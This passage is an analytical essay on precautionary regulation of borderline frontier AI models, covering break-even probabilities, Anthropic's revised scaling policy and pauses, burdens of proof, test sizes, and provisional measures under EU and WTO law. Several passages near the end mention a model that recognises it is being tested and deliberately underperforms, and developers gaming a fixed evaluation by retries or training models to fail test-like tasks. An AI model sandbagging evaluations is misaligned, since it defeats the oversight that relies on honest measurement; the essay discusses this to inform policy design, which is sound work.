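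The CDC was responsible for American children, and it had evidence of harm, not just a suspicion. Its decision was still a risk transformation, because it spared some American infants a blocked bowel while children elsewhere went on dying of diarrhoea. A regulator that holds back an AI model can easily overlook a similar loss, because the people the model would have helped may never know what they missed.

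### The break-even probability

How likely must a danger be to justify a precaution? Let p be the chance that the model is over the capability threshold. Let C be the loss from acting needlessly, including any countervailing risks. Let L be the net loss from failing to act on a real danger, which is the damage the precaution would have prevented minus the losses it would have caused.

A regulator that acts loses C if the model is harmless. A regulator that does not act loses L if the model is dangerous. Measured against the right decision in each case, the expected losses are:

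expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × C

expected loss from not acting = p × L

They are equal at the break-even probability, p*:

(1 − p*) × C = p* × L

p* = C / (C + L)

If the danger is more likely than p*, acting has the lower expected loss. If it is less likely, not acting does.

For the model that solved 66 of 150 tasks, suppose that L is 20 for each of three precautions. If the model is harmless, the loss is 1 with safeguards, 5 with a delay and 20 with a ban. (These losses are invented, and on a different scale from the values in the maximin example.) The last two columns give the expected losses at probabilities of 7% and 41%, the two ends of the range.

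| Decision | C | Break-even probability | Expected loss at 7% | Expected loss at 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the model | – | – | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 1/21 ≈ 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Delay | 5 | 5/25 = 20% | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Ban | 20 | 20/40 = 50% | 18.6 | 11.8 |

Across the whole range, safeguards are better than clearing the model and a ban is worse. A delay is worse than clearing the model at 7% but better at 41%.

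L is the expected loss from a dangerous model without safeguards, so it reflects both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. If such a model had a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe 2,000 times as bad as unnecessary filters, L would be 20.

The table compares each precaution with doing nothing, which makes the more drastic ones look better than they are. Once safeguards are available, the regulator should ask what a delay would add to them. Suppose safeguards achieve three-quarters of the benefit of a delay, leaving a loss of 5 if the model is dangerous. Choosing the delay instead increases the loss by 4 if the model is harmless and reduces it by 5 if it is dangerous, so the break-even probability of danger is 4/9, or 44%. The delay is then not worthwhile anywhere in the range. If safeguards achieve only half the benefit, the break-even probability falls to 4/14, or 29%,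 and the delay could be worthwhile again. The case for holding a model back therefore depends a good deal on how well the safeguards work, which is often easier to test than the model's hidden ability.

The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. For a single borderline model, the useful work is more modest, such as rerunning the test with a larger budget or improving the filters. If nobody does that work, the regulator bears the loss of 5 for very little benefit.

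### Where a precautionary principle adds something

Safeguards have the lower expected loss at every probability from 7% to 41%. A regulator that compares expected losses will therefore require them even without a precautionary principle. The weak version may still be useful earlier, against a developer who insists on proof before anyone compares losses. A precautionary principle could change the decision by requiring the ban, but the regulator would then have to accept a higher expected loss at every probability it considers reasonable.

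The delay is the hard case. Its expected loss is lower only if p is above 20%, which requires at least a 38% chance that the test missed 5 points. A regulator that assumes a 50% chance gets a p of 24% and orders the delay. A developer could argue for a 25% chance, which makes p about 16%, and ask for clearance. Neither has much evidence for its estimate, and comparing expected losses does not help until someone has chosen that probability.

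A precautionary principle can settle this disagreement by requiring the regulator to lean towards the upper end of the range when the evidence does not favour any part of it. The second step of the rule that Rush Stewart considers has a similar effect. Over the range, the highest expected loss is 4.7 for the delay and 8.2 for clearing the model, so a regulator that wants to limit its highest expected loss will choose the delay.

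Some defenders of precaution will find this role too small, because they give catastrophes extra weight even when the probability is known. That view is reasonable, and a regulator can express it by raising L. If L for the ban is 40 instead of 20, the ban breaks even at 33%, which is inside the range. The regulator then has to justify choosing 40, and a developer can see exactly how much extra weight disaster has been given and dispute it, which the developer could not do if a principle simply overrode the comparison.

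This argument does not work against the few people who refuse to trade any increase in the risk of catastrophe for ordinary benefits. For them, C hardly matters, and the break-even probability is close to zero.

### When the inputs are guesses

All of these losses are guesses, so a critic can fairly ask whether the formula just makes guesses look scientific. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much damage a borderline model would do. The benefits of releasing it are also uncertain, especially if they include research that nobody has done yet.

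The formula needs less information than it seems to, because only the ratio of L to C affects the result:

p* = 1 / (1 + L/C)

The regulator only has to place each precaution in one of three groups. If failing to act on a real danger (L) is more than about 13 times as bad as acting needlessly (C), p* is below 7% and the precaution is worth taking throughout the range. If it is less than about 1.4 times as bad, p* is above 41% and the precaution isn't worth taking anywhere in the range. Between those two ratios, the answer depends on p. People who disagree widely about the size of L may still put a cheap filter in the same group.

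They will not always agree, however. The next table keeps the costs the same and changes only L.

| | L = 5 | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (C = 1) | 17%, depends on p | 5%, worth it throughout | 1%, worth it throughout |
| Delay (C = 5) | 50%, worth it nowhere | 20%, depends on p | 5%, worth it throughout |
| Ban (C = 20) | 80%, worth it nowhere | 50%, worth it nowhere | 17%, depends on p |

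If L is 100, it is unclear whether the ban is worth its cost, and if L is 5, the same is true of the safeguards. Safeguards are the most robust choice when people disagree about L, because they are clearly worth their cost at the other two values in the table. None of the three values clearly supports a ban.

The people who supply the guesses also have interests. A developer knows best what a delay would cost it and has a strong incentive to exaggerate. A regulator takes the blame for a disaster but rarely for a cure that arrives two years late, so it may exaggerate L, which has no obvious ceiling. If someone puts L at a million, even the ban is justified at any probability above 0.002%, and weighing costs leads to the same result as the strictest precautionary principle.

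The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise answers, particularly about bans, but a weaker reason to abandon the calculation, because a regulator that refuses to estimate L and C still has to choose, and its choice implies a ratio between them. For example, a regulator that bans the model at a 7% chance of danger treats a false negative as more than 13 times as bad as a needless ban.

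### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic has treated precautions very differently depending on how burdensome they are. In May 2025, it put a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3 on a borderline model, and it judged that the safeguards were feasible without an unreasonable burden. It was much less willing to commit itself to a pause.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that language. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. One measure that moved to the industry recommendations is a security standard meant to stop even governments from stealing a model's weights, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,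 a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build better safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

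In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a risk offset, because the public faces the same type of catastrophe from a different company's model. The offset mainly lowers L in the break-even formula. If rivals released similar models during a delay and this removed four-fifths of the delay's benefit, L would fall from 20 to 4, and the delay would break even at a probability of danger of 5/9, or 56%, instead of 20%. If pausing alone made a catastrophe more likely overall, L would be negative, and no probability of danger would justify the pause.

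Whether one developer's pause increases the overall risk depends on how the other developers react. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer pauses and the others don't change their behaviour, this falls to about 7.8%. The pause increases the overall risk only if it pushes the risk from each of the other four above about 2.5%. That is conceivable if they relied on the fifth developer's safety research or had been competing with it on safety. But establishing it would require evidence about how those particular companies behave, beyond the general idea of a collective action problem.

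The argument is also weakest where a pause is most needed. If the developer that pauses had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from each of the others would only have to rise from 2% to about 2.25% to cancel the benefit. If it had a 4% chance, the risk from each of the others would have to rise to about 3%. A careful company can plausibly claim that the world is better off if it keeps going when its model is fairly safe, but this is harder to defend when it cannot make the model safe.

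According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. The more drastic the remedy, the more reason testers have to find that a borderline model is just under the threshold, and the less reliable the evidence becomes. A milder remedy may therefore protect the public better, because the developer is more willing to report the result that triggers it.

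### What replaced the pause

Anthropic did not give itself unlimited permission to continue. The policy contains special rules for "marginal risk" arguments, in which a company claims that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and goes ahead partly on the strength of such an argument, it has to explain itself in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The report must cover:

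- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

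That last promise is important because every developer can make a marginal-risk argument at the same time. Each of the five developers in the example can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place. If all five act on this, the 9.6% risk remains, even though they might all have preferred to stop together.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay as needed until it can do so or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety case, it must match or exceed their efforts. A third commitment, to adopt a competitor's better safeguard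 if the cost is comparable, does not necessarily involve a delay.

In the first two situations, uncertainty counts against the precaution, which reverses the usual precautionary approach. If Anthropic cannot tell how far behind its rivals are, or how careful they are, neither commitment requires it to wait. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well, but it does not commit to doing so.

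It is unclear whether either commitment now applies. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a November 2026 stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this declaration on what it expected from future models. It did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, and it was still working out what the declaration implied.

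### Williams and Freund's assessment

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted badly to the new policy. They worried mainly that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Breaking the old commitment would have drawn public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention. Keeping it would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect if the model stayed on sale.

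They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They noted a loss of trust among people who had thought the commitment was binding, an impression Anthropic had failed to correct. Some of the replacements seemed weak to them because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact in its reports. They thought it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

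They accept, however, that the collective action problem is real. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old commitment always had an escape clause. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second widened this to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new version did not lower any safeguard already in place, and the risk reports cover some models that the company uses only internally.

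Williams and Freund argue for the change by comparing three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and honoured it, which in its own view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think an honest policy is better than a promise that nobody will keep. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

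Their list leaves out a shorter pause. Falling behind is a serious objection to an open-ended pause, which might last years, but a delay of a few weeks sets a developer back far less. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing as meaning that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic chose a short pause itself, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

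*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

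This suggests that a leading developer can withstand a short pause, though it doesn't refute the argument against open-ended ones. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), though other news may have contributed.

Competition still seems to limit how much precaution Anthropic will take alone. The company will now wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to help build better ones. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), reported that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly indicates how much precaution is lost when a company has to act alone.

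### A rule that binds every developer

Anthropic's argument concerns a developer that stops while others continue. If a law holds all developers to the same standard, the careful developer no longer gives up the lead to a careless one, and the argument is much weaker. Anthropic itself draws this conclusion, stating in its policy that third-party oversight of all the leading developers, including review of their safety arguments, is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to slow it down. Ortutay reports that he would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. His proposal, made nine months after the policy changed, partly answers Williams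 and Freund's complaint about regulation.

For the model with 66 successes, a binding rule would prevent rivals from releasing an equally dangerous model during a delay. L for a delay would therefore return from 4 to 20, and the break-even probability would fall from 56% back to 20%. The competitor argument would no longer count against the delay, and the decision would again depend on how likely it is that the test hid some of the model's ability.

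However, a national law cannot bind developers abroad. Ortutay reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each day of waiting shortened the lead by a day, a single six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, and waits of 60 to 90 days per model would use up all of it after two or three models. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company could keep selling a model and doing other research while it waited to use the model for AI development. Still, some delays would threaten the lead less than an unlimited series of them.

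Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he generally considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Their argument justifies precautions of limited length, but it would not justify a regulator keeping every borderline model off the market until the evidence was perfect.

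A binding rule can also harm the public more than one company's pause does. Customers of a company that holds its model back can turn to a competitor, but if a law holds back every model above a certain level, hospitals that need one to secure their networks have no alternative, except perhaps abroad. So C falls for the developer, which no longer loses customers to its rivals, but may rise for everyone else. A regulator that considers only complaints from the industry would miss this harm to the public.

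The rule would also have to cover how developers test their models. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One tests its model with a large budget and good tools, finds that it solves 78 of the 150 tasks, and has to delay. The other uses a small budget, reports 60, and goes ahead. If a law set the same threshold for both companies but let each decide how thoroughly to test, it would bring back the problem Anthropic described, with the less careful developer setting the pace.

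## The burden of proof and when demands for evidence must end

A law that holds every developer to the same testing standard must define when a developer has tested enough. Otherwise, a careful developer may face a new request for evidence after every answer. The burden of proof decides part of this, but the phrase has three separate meanings: who must produce the evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and how strong it must be.

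### Three burdens in one phrase

The party that produces the evidence does not have to be the one that loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator could order the developer to pay for a test of 500 tasks with a large computing budget, and still clear the model unless the results showed that it was probably over the threshold. Or a government body such as AISI could do all the testing, and the regulator could hold back every model that the tests did not show to be under the threshold.

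Who bears the loss also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. If an activity counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, the company behind it has a reason not to investigate its risks closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Arcuri, who proposes that the two sides share the burden. Those who want regulation would supply some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to go ahead would supply information about the activity. In the invented case, the regulator would need such evidence to open the inquiry. It could point to AISI's finding that some models do better with larger budgets, and the developer would then have to rerun its test.

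The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts do not think the precautionary principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

A developer can bear the first two burdens without having to supply evidence indefinitely. Suppose it must run the 500 tasks, and the regulator will treat the model as over the threshold unless the upper confidence limit is below 50%. The developer does all the work, and every doubtful result counts against it. But the 500 tasks settle the result, and nobody can demand more.

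### Why "prove it is safe" has no natural end

A demand to "prove it is safe" leaves out how strong the proof must be. If it means showing that a model can never do something, no finite test is enough. Suppose a model fails all n tasks in a test. If its true success rate were r, the chance of that result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

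(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r ≈ 3/n

When an event never occurs in a series of independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about three divided by the number of trials. A model that fails all 150 tasks may therefore still have a success rate of 2%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and getting it down to the one in a billion that aviation regulators use would take about 3 billion. Likewise, a filter that stops all 150 attacks in a test may still let through 2% of similar attacks, and the test doesn't measure how well the filter stops attacks of a different kind.

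Showing that a score is below 50% is much easier than showing that it is zero, but the work depends on how close the score is to the line. If s is the score and n the number of tasks, a developer can exclude 50% with one-sided 95% confidence when

s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n) < 0.5

which means that

n > 1.645² × s(1 − s) / (0.5 − s)²

| Score, if it stays the same as the test grows | Distance to the threshold | Tasks needed |
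|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | about 65 |
| 44% | 6 points | about 186 |
| 47% | 3 points | about 750 |
| 49% | 1 point | about 6,760 |
| 49.9% | 0.1 points | about 676,500 |

The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the model's true score and the threshold, so halving that distance quadruples the number of tasks. The earlier figure of 265 tasks for a score of 44% was for a two-sided interval, which is stricter. A developer whose model is harmless, with a true score of 49.9%, could spend years trying to meet a demand that sounds reasonable.

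These figures also assume that the measured score stays the same. If the true score is 44%, the model will score above 44% on a 186-task test about half the time, and will then fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 425 tasks.

Adding more tasks does not correct for under-elicitation. If the regulator adds 5 points to every score to allow for hidden ability, a model that keeps scoring 44% needs about 6,670 tasks to pass. If it adds 6 points, no number of tasks is enough. A longer test also doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, because it can do so however many tasks there are.

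One proposed way to counter deliberate underperformance is to train the model on the dangerous task until it performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where humans can supply examples, such as known software flaws, but not for abilities beyond what humans can demonstrate.

For misuse by people, evaluators only need to outdo the attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights, and a hostile government may outdo them even if the weights are secure.

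A regulator could set a finite demand for evidence by asking whether a skilled team with privileged access, eight weeks and a stated budget managed to make the model help with an attack. The developer would then not have to show that the model cannot help with one. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence than proof of safety, and it would not cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

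### A standard fixed in advance

The simplest way to end demands for evidence is to fix the standard before anyone sees a result. The regulator could announce, for example, that a model passes a 425-task test if it solves no more than 195 tasks. A model with a true score of 50% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a true score of 44% would pass about 80% of the time.

A model with a true score of 49% would pass only about 11% of the time, although it is below the threshold. This happens because the rule decides doubtful cases against the developer. A regulator should say so when it sets the rule, so that the developer can plan for the likely outcome, for instance by having safeguards ready.

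The standard has to cover the test set-up, including the computing budget, the software tools and the number of attempts per task, as well as the pass mark. If it covers only the pass mark, the developer can choose a weak set-up, or the regulator can reject any set-up after the test.

No standard anticipates everything, so a regulator will sometimes have good reason to ask for more evidence. It should then have to name the missing evidence and the result that would satisfy it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) includes a mild version of this duty, under which a report should, where possible, give the scientists' views on the remaining uncertainties and, if necessary, identify topics for further research.

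For the model that solved 66 tasks, the regulator might write that it doubts the computing budget was large enough, wants a rerun at ten times that budget, and will accept a score under a stated limit. Writing "We still have concerns" would not be enough, because a regulator that cannot describe any result that would change its mind has in effect banned the model.

In Steel's version of the precautionary principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, uncertainty must not continually delay measures against harm. A duty to name the missing evidence similarly protects the developer from continual delay in lifting those measures.

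### When another test is worth its cost

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a decision will be, on average, if it is made with that information. Even a well-specified test therefore has no value for a decision that its result cannot change.

Vlek, in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, applies the idea to precaution, using the example of an unattended suitcase on a train between Amsterdam and The Hague. The railway can let the trains run or stop them all. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, running is worth 100 if the suitcase is harmless and 0 if it holds a bomb, while stopping is worth 60 if it is harmless and 80 if it holds a bomb. With a 20% chance of a bomb, the expected value is 80 for running and 64 for stopping. If a false alarm matters less, so that the values for stopping rise to 90 and 95, stopping has the higher expected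 value, at 91 compared with 80 for running.

The railway could also inspect the suitcase before deciding. The expected value of that third option is

P(alarming result) × value of the best choice after it + P(reassuring result) × value of the best choice after it − cost of the inspection

The railway should inspect first if doing so has a higher value than the best choice without an inspection. Vlek concludes that new information is most valuable when the decision-maker is unsure which hypothesis is right, and the test is cheap and distinguishes well between the hypotheses. New information can also improve the estimate of how bad the outcomes would be.

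The same calculation works for the model with 66 successes. With even odds that the test understated the model's ability by 5 points, the model has a 24% chance of being over the threshold. Suppose a rerun with a larger budget gives an alarming result for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, an alarming result raises the chance to about 56%, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 7%.

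The table uses the same invented losses as the break-even probabilities in the last section, and it compares each precaution only with clearing the model. The value of the rerun is how much it lowers the expected loss, not counting the rerun's own cost.

| Precaution | Break-even probability | Best choice now, at 24% | After a reassuring result, at 7% | After an alarming result, at 56% | Value of the rerun |
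|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 5% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | 0 |
| Delay | 20% | Delay | Clear | Delay | 2.1 |
| Ban | 50% | Clear | Clear | Ban | 0.8 |

The regulator will require safeguards whatever the result of the rerun, so it has no reason to wait for it, and the developer can't use the rerun to postpone them. If the choice is between a delay and clearance, the rerun is worth up to 2.1, more than half of the delay's current expected loss of 3.8.

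Good safeguards also make further evidence less valuable. Suppose the model already has safeguards that achieve three-quarters of the benefit of a delay. Adding a delay would then lose 5 if the model is harmless and save only 5 if it is dangerous, so the rerun is worth about 0.2 in deciding whether to delay. If the burden of the rerun, including what the public loses by waiting, exceeds that, the regulator should stop asking for it.

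The rule also limits how many tests a regulator can order in a row. If the first rerun is reassuring, the chance of danger is 7%, and a second rerun is worth only about 0.24 for the choice between delay and clearance. After two reassuring results, the chance is about 2%. A third rerun is then worth nothing on its own, because an alarming result would raise the chance only to 7%, well below the 20% needed for a delay. Two more reruns together would be worth only about 0.05.

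Developers with bad results can use the same reasoning. After one alarming rerun, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is 56%. One reassuring result would only bring it back to 24%, so the delay would continue. Two would bring it down to 7%, and the opportunity to seek them is worth about 1.0. A regulator that valued each test separately would wrongly refuse the developer that opportunity.

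The calculation assumes that each rerun can be wrong for different reasons. Two reruns with the same tools would probably miss the same abilities, so the second would be less useful than calculated. A regulator making a second request should therefore ask for a different approach, such as using new software tools or a team that has not worked with the model.

The accuracy of the test is an estimate, and a regulator that wants more evidence can exaggerate it. Munthe (2020) writes in the encyclopedia article *Precautionary Principle* that standard ethics and decision theory have had difficulty determining when and how long to delay a decision for better information. He thinks the question is partly ethical, because any answer affects how much people give up for precaution. He is right that the formula cannot settle how much a lost month of medical research matters. But the regulator can still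 use it, with only rough numbers, to rule out a test whose possible results would all lead to the same decision.

### Provisional measures in European and trade law

A regulator can impose a provisional remedy while somebody gathers the missing evidence, and set a date for reviewing the remedy, rather than acting permanently or waiting. Provisional remedies have been used in law for decades, with mixed results.

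Under the 2000 Communication, precautionary measures stay in force, with no fixed deadline, as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. If the data never improve, officials can end the measures by deciding that society will tolerate the remaining risk, but the Communication does not require them to make that decision.

The European Commission reversed the burden of proof only for some products. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the law treats them as hazardous until companies do the scientific work to show otherwise. For other products, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer, but the Commission wanted officials to consider this case by case and refused to make it a general rule. Even for drugs, the standard is "sufficient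 certainty", which has no numerical threshold.

Trade law is stricter about what a government must do while a provisional measure is in force. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement covers measures to protect human, animal and plant health ("sanitary and phytosanitary" measures), and normally requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for them. Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally without it. As WTO judges read the article, four conditions must all hold:

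- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The first two conditions concern adopting the measure, and the last two concern keeping it. *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Lang, 2008) describes the first case whose outcome depended on these conditions, in which the United States challenged Japanese rules against the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan banned imports of apples, cherries, walnuts and several other crops unless the exporting country had an effective treatment, usually fumigation and cold storage. After an exporter showed that the treatment worked on one variety of apple, Japan required further tests for each additional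 variety.

The United States argued that there was no evidence that variety mattered, and that a 48-year-old rule could hardly be provisional. The WTO panel found that, even if the rule counted as provisional, Japan had not met its duties to seek information and review the rule. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, agreed. It did not set a general time limit for review, because a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get and on the nature of the measure.

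Developers often release several versions of the same model, and an AI regulator could easily repeat Japan's mistake by demanding the full set of tests for each. If nothing suggests that a small update affects the dangerous ability, a short check of a few tasks should be enough. The Appellate Body's flexible time limit also makes sense for AI, because rerunning a test with a bigger budget may take days, while the laboratory trial with 153 novices gave each participant eight weeks.

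Lang objects that, under the current reading, a government that neglects its research loses the right to keep the measure. He would treat the research and the review as duties separate from that right. A government that ignored them would still be in breach, but it would be required to do the research while the measure stayed in place.

This is persuasive when the danger is serious, since the public should not lose its protection because an official missed a deadline. But it leaves the developer waiting for an official who has little reason to hurry. If several remedies are available, a missed review date could end the most burdensome one, such as a delay, and leave milder safeguards in place.

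### Provisional bans that lasted

The European Union's ban on growth hormones in livestock shows how long a provisional measure can last. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EU began restricting the hormones in 1981 and fully implemented its ban on meat from treated animals in 1989. After losing a WTO case to the United States and Canada, it revised the ban in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/74/EC* (2003). The directive made the ban on oestradiol 17β permanent because the EU's scientific committee considered the hormone a complete carcinogen. The ban on five others, including testosterone and progesterone, was provisional because the evidence did not allow a numerical estimate of the risk.

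The European Commission funded studies on all six hormones, requested data from the governments that allowed them, and published an open call for evidence. Its scientific committee reviewed new findings in 2000 and 2002, and kept its original conclusions both times. The committee also held that no safe level of intake could be established for any of the six.

The directive required the Commission to keep looking for information and to keep the provisional ban under "regular review", but set no end date. The same article did set a deadline for a different task, giving the Commission two years to report on alternatives to oestradiol for certain sick cattle. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Hormones in Meat* still describes the prohibition as current law, more than twenty years after the EU called it provisional.

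The WTO did not settle the matter either. Its Appellate Body reviewed the provisional ban under Article 5.7 in 2008 but made no finding on whether the ban complied. In 2009 the two sides agreed to give more American beef duty-free access to Europe, according to the US trade representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. The beef had to come from untreated animals, so the agreement eased the trade dispute without answering the scientific question.

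South Korea's restrictions on Japanese food after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 followed a similar course. SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports* reports that a WTO panel accepted Korea's adoption of import bans and testing rules in 2011 and 2012, but found that keeping them broke the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body reversed most of the panel's findings in 2019, and the restrictions stayed. *Are Korea's Import Bans on Japanese Foods Based on Scientific Principles?* (2019) complains that the answer to its title was still uncertain after all this litigation.

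The panel's approach was still useful, because a remedy that is justified on the day of the accident may not be justified years later. The hormone case is the more worrying precedent for AI. The EU's review of the evidence changed nothing because the research could not provide what the rule required. If tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, every yearly review of a provisional ban will reach the same result.

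A review date therefore needs a default, which is the decision that takes effect if nobody makes another one. The fairest default depends on who failed to act. If the developer has not run the named test by the deadline, the regulator can keep treating the model as over the threshold. If the developer has run it and the regulator has not responded, the delay can end. If both have acted and the result is still borderline, testing ends and the rule about who loses an inconclusive case applies.

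### How REACH divides the burdens

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has some defaults of this kind. The regulation, in force since 2007, states that the precautionary principle underpins it, but it assigns the burdens differently at each stage.

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. Without the data it may not sell the substance, a rule known as "no data, no market". The list of required data is finite, and gets longer when the yearly amount reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The company may start production three weeks after submitting its registration unless the agency objects.

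National authorities can later evaluate a registered substance and ask the company for more information, but they must give reasons and set a deadline for the reply. The authorities have a deadline too, normally 12 months from when the evaluation starts or the new information arrives. If they miss it, the law deems the evaluation finished.

The most dangerous substances need authorisation. After a set date, a company may not use them unless it shows either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. A company that applied in time may continue its use until the authorities decide. For ordinary restrictions, the authorities must make the case that the risk is unacceptable.

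Outcomes under REACH thus tend to go against companies that do not supply data and authorities that do not decide in time. The next table compares the stages of REACH with the other rules.

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | How strong it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU approval of drugs and pesticides, as described in 2000 | The company | The company | Enough to evaluate the risk with "sufficient certainty" |
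| SPS Article 5.7 | The government that restricts imports | The exporter, while the government keeps researching and reviewing | Enough for a "more objective" assessment |
| REACH registration | The company | The company | A complete set of the listed data |
| REACH authorisation | The company | The company | Adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it |
| REACH restriction | The authorities | The authorities | An unacceptable risk |

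In the Article 5.7 row, the government has to look for the evidence, but another party suffers while it is missing. This arrangement is the most likely to drag on, because the government can be content to leave the ban in place. In the other rows, the party that loses when the evidence is inconclusive must also produce that evidence, so it has a reason to finish the research.

An AI regulator could copy the deadlines, but probably not exactly what happens when they pass. When an evaluation under REACH lapses, the chemical usually stays on the market, and people have already used it for years. A new AI model has no such record, which is a reason to keep safeguards in place after a deadline passes, even if a delay ends.

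### Gaming a fixed standard and abusing an open one

Developers can game any standard they know in advance. If a model fails the 425-task test, the developer can make a trivial change and try again. A model with a true score of 50% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. The developer could also train the model to do badly on tasks like those in the test while leaving the dangerous ability intact.

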